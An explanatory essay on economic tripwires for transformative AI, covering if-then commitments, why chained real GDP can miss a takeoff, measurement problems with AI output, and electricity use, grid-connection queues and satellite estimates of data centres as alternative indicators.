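# Governance tripwires for transformative AI that do not depend on national accounts

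## What a tripwire is and what it has to detect

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether and when it will arrive, which makes it hard to legislate for. A tripwire lets policymakers, or the companies that build AI, prepare without first resolving that disagreement. They choose a quantity they can measure repeatedly, set the level at which it would start to worry them, and decide in advance what they will do if it reaches that level.

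A tripwire based on real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces adjusted for price changes, could miss a very large change in what machines can do, because statisticians keep reweighting the underlying index towards whatever people currently spend money on. Other quantities it could track include electricity use, the output of chip factories, the stock of computing power, the share of AI research that AI itself does, and certain prices and interest rates. Whether any of them would work depends on what the tripwire is for.

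### Transformative AI and takeoff

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" as a working term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky also described some systems that would probably qualify. One of these descriptions is almost measurable: AI that can do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that rates twelve economic series every month for signs of such a transformation, requires the change to be fast.

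Takeoff is a large, sustained acceleration in AI capabilities or in the production that AI makes possible. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom timed it from human-level AI to AI far beyond the human level. A later report from Open Philanthropy focused mostly on an earlier period, from AI that is less able than people but already hugely consequential to human-level AI. Others have defined takeoff by economic growth. The researcher Paul Christiano, for example, describes a "slow" takeoff as roughly one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

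Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to that last approach. Kokotajlo argues that what matters for policy is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to arrive together. In what Kokotajlo admits is a loose historical parallel, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. The argument establishes only that GDP could be a late signal, but that is already a serious defect in an alarm.

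### The parts of a tripwire

The vocabulary comes from AI safety. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six possible future AI abilities that could be worth preparing for and making commitments about in advance. Karnofsky's earlier essay that year, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through an example in detail. If a model could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, its developer may release it only in a form from which determined users cannot extract that help, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

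Testers look for such an ability in one model at a time. An economic tripwire has the same parts but uses a statistic for a company, an industry or a country. One example is a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, that starts to scale up only once the capital share of income passes 80%. The indicator is the capital share, the portion of a country's income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other property rather than to workers. The threshold is 80%, far above anything the United States has recorded, and the response is the payment.

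That proposal has no exit condition, a rule for when the response ends, so it is unclear whether the payment would shrink again if the share slipped back to 79%. A series that hovers around its threshold would switch the policy on and off. The usual fix is to set the exit threshold below the entry threshold, say at 75% for a full year. In Karnofsky's weapons example, the restriction instead holds until the developer has adequate safeguards, however long that takes. This seems better for dangerous capabilities, because a model that could help build a weapon in March will still be able to in June. If lifting the restriction depended on the indicator falling, it might never be lifted.

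The threshold also has to leave enough lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the point when a response would be too late. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest the dangerous ability is fairly near, without waiting for clear proof. An economic threshold needs the same buffer, plus the time statisticians take to publish the number.

### Agreeing on the response beforehand

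Legislatures normally respond to events after they happen. If AI speeds up events much more than it speeds up lawmaking, the only policies that arrive in time will be those already enacted and set to take effect when a specified condition is met. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that very rapid AI progress would outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

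A tripwire could also help people who disagree about the future to support the same policy. Someone who expects wages to collapse wants a basic income now, while someone who doesn't thinks it would waste money as long as people still have jobs. Both could vote for a basic income that starts only when the capital share reaches 80%, since the second person expects never to pay for it. Karnofsky makes this point about safety rules for AI models, where people who think a dangerous ability is decades away can accept a commitment that will require little more than some testing if they are right.

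The bargain holds only while both sides trust the indicator. A sceptic who suspects that it will cross its threshold for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a change in accounting rules, faces a real risk of having to keep their side of the bargain anyway. A person who fears a takeoff within a few years gains nothing from an indicator that lags behind the others. Much of the old disagreement is therefore likely to return as a dispute over which series to use and where to set the threshold.

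### Three different events

"AI transforming the economy" can refer to any of three events: a software intelligence explosion, an industrial takeoff, or the broad replacement of human labour. These events could happen together or years apart, and they would leave different evidence.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI does more and more of the work of improving AI software. Better software yields more and better automated researchers, which improve the software again, and this loop compresses years of progress into months or less. It can run on chips that developers already have. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use an improved system for AI research almost at once, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they list several factors that could slow the loop, including the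 computing power that experiments need and training runs that can take three months or more.

An explosion of this kind needs no new factory or power station, so outsiders might see very little of it. The best evidence would be a company's own records of what fraction of research contributions came from AI, how fast its algorithms were becoming more efficient, and how it divided its spending between human researchers and computing. New products might reveal it, but a company can use its best systems internally for some time before it sells them.

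*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, calls the extreme case a "silent intelligence explosion". AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off a rapid explosion, so extremely capable systems arrive in a world much like today's, with its main institutions unchanged. The paper contrasts this with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI first drives growth across many industries and puts large numbers of people out of work, and the intelligence explosion comes later. Economic statistics would give warning of an explosion that followed a turbocharged economy, but practically none of a silent one.

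Forethought itself thinks the silent path gets more attention than it deserves, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and existing AI already looks close to being able to change a lot. That is reasonable, but economic data don't yet confirm it. In its July 2026 ratings, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found output growth around its historical average and no break in productivity growth, which is consistent with the early stages of either path.

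An industrial takeoff would be much harder to hide. Machines build more machines, factories and power plants with little human labour, so the supply of workers no longer limits production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, adds robots and chips in place of workers, and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Getting there would take longer. In the simulations, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years.

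Some early signs would be misleading. Investors would bid against everyone else for machine tools and construction workers, so Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks factories might well hire more people during the boom. An analyst waiting for cheap goods and factories without workers would miss the start of the boom. The scenario assumes AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, and Binder does not consider current systems close to that.

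AI can broadly replace human labour without self-improving software or robot factories. Employers find, task by task, that AI does the work for less than the wage, and they stop hiring. This shows up in payrolls, wages, unemployment benefit claims and receipts from taxes on earnings. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises a model by Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. At that point a government can no longer fund itself from income tax on wages. The 80% capital share is a tripwire for this event, but a software explosion could happen inside a few companies without changing that share at all.

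### What national accounts are, and when they arrive

Another drawback of the capital share is that it comes from the national accounts, the official books of a country's economy. Statisticians add up what households, firms and governments spend, produce and earn, and use the totals to compute GDP, productivity and the division of income between labour and capital. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis does this every quarter. Anyone who chose the capital share to avoid GDP would still have to wait for the same office to publish.

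The first estimate of GDP takes about a month. On 30 July, the Bureau reported that GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1% that markets had expected. Numera Analytics' *Despite GDP report, US economy is poised to accelerate in 2027* (2026) attributed nearly all of the weakness to imports and noted that private spending had grown at a 4% rate, its fastest in three years. So even a new GDP figure can support two quite different readings of the same quarter.

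The Bureau's first estimate relies on incomplete data, and the Bureau normally revises it twice over the following two months as fuller returns come in. Each year it also revises several past years, and about every five years it overhauls the accounts. The first estimate usually leaves out company profits, which are needed to calculate the capital share. The detailed tables that Binder used take so long to assemble that in August 2026 the latest set still described 2017.

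If a takeoff began on 1 January, the first official growth figure to cover it would appear at the end of April. By then, physical output would have grown by about a quarter at Binder's rate for a fully automated economy, and a software intelligence explosion might have produced several years' worth of AI progress. A basic income could tolerate this delay, because households can get through a few bad months more easily than a government can regain control of a technology that has outpaced it.

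Revisions do not correct every error in the national accounts. The research group Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that official statistics miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It estimates that the omission has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

The capital share is more reliable than real GDP in one respect, because it is a ratio of two sums in current dollars and needs no price index. It is still easy to misread. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated it "strong evidence" of transformation, its highest grade, while finding no decisive evidence across the twelve series together. The Lab compares recent values with a range simulated from the series' behaviour up to 2019, holding the trend flat from 2010. By design, this counts a persistent trend as evidence,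 and the capital share received the grade because it kept climbing as it had before, not because of a sudden change. Counting a persistent trend is defensible in a monitor, but a law that released money at the same grade would already be paying out.

### Tests for an indicator

Policymakers need to know what moves a number, and in which direction, before they attach a policy to it. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a rising ratio of capital to output as one sign of an approaching "economic singularity". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left it out because the ratio might rise while firms accumulated equipment that had yet to pay off, then fall as each machine produced more. An indicator that could plausibly move in either direction cannot have a threshold. If many unrelated things push an indicator up, as heatwaves do electricity use, its threshold will give false alarms by being crossed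 when there is no takeoff.

An event takes time to change the measured quantity, and somebody then takes time to publish the change. Bond prices appear within seconds, but they reflect what investors believe, which may be wrong. Power stations take years to build, but a regulator can count the applications before construction begins. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped another of Nordhaus's indicators, how easily capital can replace labour, partly because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain.

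A tripwire may also have to depend on information from the firms it is meant to restrain. Tax offices hold payroll data and grid operators hold electricity data, but Chan and colleagues note that much of the evidence on automated AI research exists only inside the companies doing it. Current reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or do not specify what to report, and the figures that some companies volunteer are incomplete and uneven.

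Finally, an indicator can read too high or too low, whether by accident or through manipulation. Karnofsky notes that an AI model may look weak in tests because the testers did not know how to get the best out of it, or strong because it had memorised similar problems. Economic series have similar errors, and attaching money or permissions to a threshold gives people a reason to produce them. If a rule took effect once AI made 90% of a laboratory's research contributions, the laboratory would have a strong interest in what counts as a contribution. Regulators could not yet appeal to an agreed definition, since Chan and colleagues leave the precise marking of an intelligence explosion to future work. Electricity use is harder to misreport because the generator, the grid operator and the customer each keep a record of it.

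## Why real GDP can miss a takeoff

A takeoff could raise the growth rate of real GDP, leave it unchanged or even lower it. This is because of how statisticians combine many goods into a single number. For each good, they multiply the growth in its quantity by its share of current spending, then add up the results:

growth of real GDP = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + ...

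If a good accounts for 20% of spending and people buy 1% more of it, real GDP rises by 0.2%. This calculation covers only consumer goods, but real GDP can still miss a takeoff when investment and trade are included.

A chained index updates the shares each period to match current spending, then links the periods' growth rates. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis switched to chaining in 1996. Before that, it valued every year's output at the prices of one base year, and computer prices were falling so fast that the growth rate depended heavily on which base year it picked.

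### How an abundant good loses its weight

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that makes only apples and brass. At first people buy three units of each, at a dollar a unit. Then a much better way to make brass cuts its price to ten cents, and people buy fifteen units of it. The price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output has tripled, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has grown by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis now uses a Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of these two output ratios and gives growth of 102%.

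Now suppose that brass makers repeat the feat every year, so that output rises fivefold each time and the price falls by nine tenths.

| Year | Brass's share of spending at the start | Growth in brass output | Growth in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 400% | 102% |
| 2 | 33% | 400% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 400% | 41% |
| 4 | 11% | 400% | 23% |
| 5 | 6% | 400% | 13% |

Progress in brass never slows down, but its contribution to GDP growth fades. After five years, people have 3,125 times as much brass, but chained real GDP has risen less than sevenfold. The essay *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease* also finds that exponential progress in one part of an otherwise static economy raises GDP growth only temporarily.

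The fading depends on demand. Brass's share of spending shrinks because its price falls by a larger factor than its quantity rises. If people had bought twenty times as much brass at a tenth of the price, its share would have grown. The shares of many important goods have grown while people still wanted much more of them, then shrunk once people had nearly enough.

Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. On this view, smooth growth in the past is almost no evidence about whether an AI takeoff would be smooth, because AI will probably fail to make some goods cheaper, and those goods will come to dominate the index. The argument is strongest for a series that values past output at recent prices. Wentworth thinks the conclusion also holds for chained indices, but accepts that a dramatic advance in one sector raises their growth for a few years.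 The brass boom would have been obvious in its first year, but brass started at half of all spending, while AI started at well under 1%.

### Full automation with growth of 1.5%

Wentworth's argument depends on there being some good that the new technology does not improve much. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives an example in which growth ends up slow even though machines can make everything (Trammell 2025, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*). The population is fixed, and each person's satisfaction is log(x₁) + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of two goods that person has. Extra units of good 2 always add the same satisfaction, while extra units of good 1 add less and less. Once a person has more than one unit of good 1, another unit of it adds less than a unit of good 2 would.

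1. Before automation, only good 1 exists. Its output grows by 2% a year, and so does GDP.
2. When output reaches one unit per person, a breakthrough fully automates production and also makes good 2 possible. For fourteen years productivity in both goods grows at 30% a year, which multiplies total capacity by about 67. People already have as much of good 1 as they want at the going price, so all the extra capacity goes into good 2. They end up with one unit of good 1 and about 66 units of good 2, at equal prices.
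3. Productivity in good 1 then starts to grow by 100% a year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its relative price halves, so it continues to take 1/67 of spending. GDP growth is 100% × 1/67 plus 0% × 66/67, or about 1.5% a year.

Output of good 1, the only good that existed before automation, now doubles every year, yet measured GDP growth is below its old rate of 2%. A statistical office that computed a Fisher index once a year would report even lower growth, about 1.1%, because it would give some weight to good 1's lower price at the end of each year. If good 2 had never been invented, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, but everybody would be worse off.

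Trammell's example has a weakness as a warning about GDP tripwires, because GDP grows by 30% a year for fourteen years before it slows down. Any sensible tripwire would have gone off in the first year. The example shows that GDP growth can be low while progress is extremely fast, but not that a takeoff could begin without a GDP boom. Some of Trammell's later examples come closer to showing that.

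### Food, string quartets and the order of events

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet. Once people listen to more than a negligible amount of music, its quantity grows by 1% a year. People can only enjoy so much of any one good in a day, so as food becomes plentiful they spend a growing share of their money on quartets. As that share approaches 100%, GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

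Growth never rises in this example, yet people eat as well as they would have if the quartet had never been invented, and they have music too. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) points out that without the invention, GDP would eventually be higher by an arbitrarily large margin.

Suppose that the quartets later disappear. GDP falls again, because people were spending most of their money on them. The economy now produces exactly what it would have produced if the quartets had never existed, but its measured GDP is lower. Economists call this path dependence. Each good's growth counts according to its share of spending at the time, so the index depends on how the economy reached its current output as well as on the output itself.

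The effect can be substantial. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) models three countries whose economies start out identical and end up identical, but improve their industries along different paths. Standard methods would put their growth at between 2% and 3.5% a year. Over thirty years, that difference would make one economy look about 55% larger than another with the same output.

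Path dependence would disappear if everyone had the same homothetic preferences, meaning that a person whose budget doubled would buy twice as much of everything. Spending shares would then depend only on relative prices, and a chained index would rise exactly in line with a consistent measure of satisfaction. In reality, spending shares also depend on income. A billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on basic food than someone close to starving.

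Trammell argues that GDP has been a good guide to prosperity, despite the strangeness of the index, because we have tested it by comparing countries and periods rather than possible futures. Suppose there is a list of possible inventions in which the first grows by 5% a year, the second by half that rate, the third by a third of it, and so on. A society that reaches the tenth invention is better off than one that stops at the second, but its long-run growth is 0.5% a year instead of 2.5%. Even in that world, GDP would be higher in richer countries than in poorer ones in any given year, in good years than in bad ones, and in later centuries than in earlier ones. It would mislead only someone comparing possible futures, which is the comparison a tripwire is for.

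Switching to productivity statistics would not help. Labour productivity is real GDP divided by hours worked, so it has the same defect.

### Goods that become free one after another

Trammell also models an economy in which no good stays scarce. It has an endless series of goods, and each gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until it becomes free and unlimited. The goods reach that point at different times. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* have more or less reached it already, since anyone can open as many as they like, and readers spend their money on new books instead.

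At any moment, people spend only on the goods that are next in line to become free. A good that is about to become free grows extremely fast but takes almost none of the spending. In Trammell's equations, a good's growth rate multiplied by its spending weight is always 4. A good halfway along the paid part of the line has a weight of 1.386 and a growth rate of 2.885 per unit of time. For a good with only a hundredth of the way left, the figures are 0.184 and 21.71. (The weights are densities along a continuous line, so they can exceed 1.) GDP growth is therefore 4 per unit of time, forever. The model does not fix the length of a unit of time, but if it is two centuries, growth is a familiar 2% a year.

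Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the richest countries has stayed so steady since their populations stopped growing quickly. That seems plausible. But in the model, the line moves at a constant speed. If AI made goods become free ten times as quickly, the growth rate would be ten times as high. A chained index can therefore miss explosive growth in each good taken separately but still register a general acceleration, which should reassure anyone who watches GDP.

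### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that as some industries become more productive, an economy shifts towards services that do not, and overall productivity growth falls. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, found that this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, was an important reason US productivity growth slowed after the Second World War.

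In a comment on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel argued that the example was still basically Baumol's cost disease, and rebuilt it without any invention or automation. In Riedel's version, both goods are available from the start, productivity grows much more slowly in good 2, and people do not want good 2 until they have enough of good 1. GDP growth then falls from the fast rate to the slow one, as in Trammell's version. A general speed-up may not prevent this. If the old good was growing by 5% and the new one by 1%, and AI tripled both rates, GDP growth would still end up at 3%, below the original 5%.

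Trammell accepted the comparison to Baumol's cost disease but noted one difference. People who cite the cost disease against forecasts of explosive growth usually mean that only humans can provide certain goods, such as handmade crafts. Critics reply that few such goods exist. In Trammell's example, machines make everything, and growth still slows because they also make something new.

Riedel and Trammell disagreed more seriously about timing. Riedel saw no particular reason for consumers to shift towards slow-growing goods just when AI arrives, and so considered the past a reasonable guide. Trammell replied that the technology that automates existing production would probably also create new products, so AI's arrival would itself cause the shift. Riedel answered that it is hard to name a product that nobody could make without full automation. Riedel's argument on that point seems stronger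 to me, and Trammell would also be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the acceleration.

The older version of the argument is more pressing for a tripwire because AI will probably automate some work well before it automates everything. During that period, ordinary cost disease is enough to hold down GDP growth.

### Errors of measurement

Everything so far assumes that statisticians know every price and quantity exactly. They do not, and AI makes their job harder. A free chatbot has no price, so it gets no weight however many people use it. When a new product arrives at a price well below what its first buyers would have paid, the index also leaves out the difference.

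Much of the work on AI also takes place inside firms. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that when a company builds a model, cleans up its data or reorganises its staff around a new tool, accountants usually record the spending as an ordinary cost rather than an investment. Productivity can look worse at first because the costs come years before the benefits. Statisticians also often value software that a firm makes for itself at its production cost, so if engineers double a model's usefulness without spending more, recorded output stays the same. GDP leaves out some of AI's costs too, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks, so it can overstate AI's net benefits as well as understate them.

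Economists have proposed several fixes. GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, uses surveys of how much money people would accept to give up a free product. Satellite accounts, which are extra tables published alongside the main accounts, would bring together AI spending now scattered across many industries. Brookings also proposes an index of AI use, broken down by industry and region, based on the counts of processed text that AI companies already keep for billing. That index could start long before anyone reforms the national accounts, but it would depend on the companies' cooperation and would count a trivial request the same as a valuable one of equal length.

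Even if all these repairs were perfect, the index would still be path dependent, so some economists have tried to replace it. Jaravel and Lashkari (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, developed a measure that remains valid when spending shares change with income. It expresses each level of welfare as the spending needed to reach it at a fixed set of prices.

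Trammell and Jones start instead from the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from how much pay people give up for a small reduction in their risk of death. They estimate that lifetime wellbeing in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional methods show it roughly doubling. But their estimate is too sensitive to the interest rate to base a threshold on. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, the same method shows a fall of more than half.

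### AI output that grew by more than 2,000% a year

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, tries to measure how much AI the United States produces. It converts projections of data centres' electricity use into hours of chip time, then prices those hours at rental rates. This method puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

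To turn spending into output, they assumed that half of the computing served users and half went into developing models. They applied a price index for AI of constant test performance, which fell by about 94% a year, to the first half. For the second half, they used an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two thirds each year. By this method, AI output grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or roughly 24-fold each year.

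Very little of AI's growth appears in GDP. AI is still a small part of total spending, and its prices fall almost as fast as its quantity rises. Most of it is also an input that other firms buy, which accountants subtract when they calculate final output. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all of AI's quality improvements had passed directly into final goods, they would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and do not claim that errors in measuring AI have materially distorted the headline figures so far.

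The method's main weakness is its link between test scores and economic value. A model that scores far higher may be worth only slightly more to someone who uses it to tidy up emails. The even split between serving users and developing models is based on anecdotal evidence, and the method assumes that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same.

The paper also estimates that the AI sector's value added in 2025 was about $250 billion at 2025 prices, but $31 trillion in 2023 dollars after adjusting for quality. The adjusted figure is about the size of the whole US economy, and it is hard to believe that Americans received that much in additional goods and services. The spending figures are more reliable, and they more than doubled each year without any quality adjustment.

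Economists who looked for hidden growth from computers and the internet found that GDP missed some of the benefits, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey accept those findings but argue that AI could be different, because human time and attention limited how much earlier technologies could help, while AI may replace the human. Once AI competes mainly with workers rather than with last year's AI, its price might fall more slowly. Its growth would then start to feed into GDP, perhaps abruptly, and a government that had been waiting for GDP to move would have very little warning.

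### Fixed prices and explosive growth

Never updating the weights creates the opposite problem, because measured output can soar when little else has changed. Wentworth suggested that GDP at 1960 prices would at least convey how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. But if somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, as Trammell imagines, output at last year's prices would be astronomical, and the world would be mostly the same apart from the free orange juice. Riedel gives the real example of transistors, which cost about $1,000 each in 1949. Factories now make nearly 10²¹ of them a year, so at 1949 prices the transistors alone would be worth about 10²⁴ dollars.

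Riedel also considered measuring a future economy by how many copies of today's basket of goods it could afford. That measure follows whichever item in the basket improves most slowly, which brings back the cost disease. Chaining is a reasonable compromise between these extremes. Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf defend it in *Measuring Aggregate Economic Activity*, where they prefer the Fisher index to other common measures, partly because it has a welfare interpretation under mild conditions.

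GDP may still grow explosively. If robots can make everything, including more robots, and their owners reinvest a constant share of output, output grows at a rate equal to that share times the number of robots one robot can build in a year. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests that the physical limit on reproduction is very high. He treats growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate as a natural central case under full automation, with enormous uncertainty in both directions.

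Trammell also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Across these scenarios, Trammell's median forecast is that growth peaks at about ten times its present rate, which would be 20% or more a year in a country that now grows by 2%. So even the leading critic of GDP as a measure of AI progress thinks GDP growth will probably rise a great deal eventually.

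### What ordinary growth is worth as evidence

Ordinary GDP growth is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 20% chance that a takeoff has begun, and expects ordinary growth in 95% of years without a takeoff and 40% of years with one. A year of ordinary growth should lower the analyst's estimate from 20% to about 10%, which is still too high to justify dropping precautions.

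How much weaker ordinary GDP growth becomes as evidence against a takeoff depends on the kind of takeoff. A software intelligence explosion inside a few companies would almost always leave growth looking ordinary, so an analyst who sees ordinary growth should hardly lower their estimate that one is happening. An industrial takeoff would raise the output of many goods at once, leaving fewer slow-growing goods to absorb the spending, so ordinary growth would be stronger evidence against it.

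Fast growth is much stronger evidence. The fastest sustained growth on record is about 10% a year, which several East Asian economies reached while catching up with richer countries. If the United States grew by 15% a year for two years when it wasn't recovering from a slump, a takeoff would be one of the few possible explanations.

A GDP threshold could reasonably trigger a response on its own, as a late backstop. Other alarms should take effect whether or not GDP has crossed that threshold, and a return to ordinary growth should not end a response that has already started. Earlier warning has to come from quantities that keep their meaning when prices collapse. Energy consumption, which Trammell suggests tracking for some purposes, is one such quantity because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whatever it costs.

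## Electricity use

Chips and robots run on electricity, so a takeoff that needs more of them also needs more power. Utilities meter that power in physical units, so measuring it doesn't require a price index.

Trammell recommends tracking energy only to show how quickly civilisation is using up the resources within its reach, and prefers other measures of how well off people are. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes energy in its monthly ratings because it expects automated growth to need a lot of energy even if computing becomes far more efficient.

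A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast a site uses electricity, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures how much it has used. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, or about 0.2% of annual US generation.

### From annual estimates to hourly load

The slowest figures on electricity use are annual. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which compiles energy statistics for governments, estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also reports that use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects all data centres together to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity.

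*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The report is from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. In its central case, consumption grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, then reaches 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, in 2030. With all the report's uncertainties combined, the 2030 figure could be from 521 to 843 TWh.

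All of these data-centre figures are modelled estimates, although the national total is measured. Smith and colleagues multiply the number of servers in use by the estimated power draw of each, then add storage, networking and cooling. They published in June 2026, but 2024 was the last year for which they had complete shipment data. Other methods give quite different results. Canary Media reported an estimate of 313 TWh for 2025, about a third more than the 234 TWh that Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies.

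The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes monthly figures for electricity generation about two months after the month they cover, along with forecasts. In January, the EIA (2026) expected electricity use to grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027. The November edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put growth in generation at 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. Generation and use differ, but they move together closely enough to show that the EIA had changed its forecast of which year would have faster growth. A tripwire should therefore use the measured figures and ignore the forecasts.

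Grid operators have the most up-to-date consumption data because they must continuously match supply to demand. The American Public Power Association singles out two regions where US demand is growing especially fast. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the grid in one, which covers most of Texas, and PJM manages the grid in the other, which stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois. Both operators publish hourly demand, but their totals combine data centres with homes and factories.

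Regional figures would still show a surge well before national ones. S&P Global expects data centres in Texas to draw 13.5 GW from the grid in 2026, 36% more than in 2025. It forecasts growth of more than 50% in Ohio and Iowa, and more than 100% in Indiana. In Virginia, data centres already use over a quarter of all electricity, according to EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

### 474 gigawatts of requests in Texas

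Developers apply for a grid connection long before they need the power, so applications should give earlier warning than consumption. In June 2026, large customers had asked ERCOT for 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centres (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August, requests had reached 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The increase in those six weeks was more than twice the 13.5 GW that all Texas data centres were likely to draw.

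If developers built everything and ran it at full capacity all year, these projects would use about 4,150 TWh a year, nearly as much as all US power plants generate. The requests also total more than three times 148 GW, the connection capacity that Smith and colleagues calculate for all US data centres in 2030. Most of the queue therefore cannot become working data centres any time soon. A developer can apply at several sites for one data centre and build wherever power is available first, or apply without having a customer.

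On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections and ordered an audit of the connection queue. ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) put the demand under review at about 200 GW. ERCOT later planned to survey more than 400 data centres and aimed to finish the audit by December (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026).

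Officials told a public meeting that the pause could also change ERCOT's next long-term load forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Once a government restricts connections, flat electricity use no longer shows that demand for AI has levelled off.

Forecasts based on expected connections can also raise electricity prices before any new load appears. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) notes that some industry observers blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts more than any real increase in load. Prices rose much less in Texas, where they depend less on forecasts.

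### Permits and satellite images

Epoch AI avoids the queue by tracking data centres that builders have at least started. Its staff find a site through news reports, permits or older images, then buy high-resolution satellite pictures of it. AI chips give off so much heat that most modern AI data centres have large cooling units outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to turn those units into an estimate of power:

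IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak facility overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, and the facility overhead adds the power for cooling and everything else on the site. By default, Epoch AI sets the facility overhead at 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other companies.

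The staff counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Each tower has two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. They expect an estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors can be larger, as when they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and the model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

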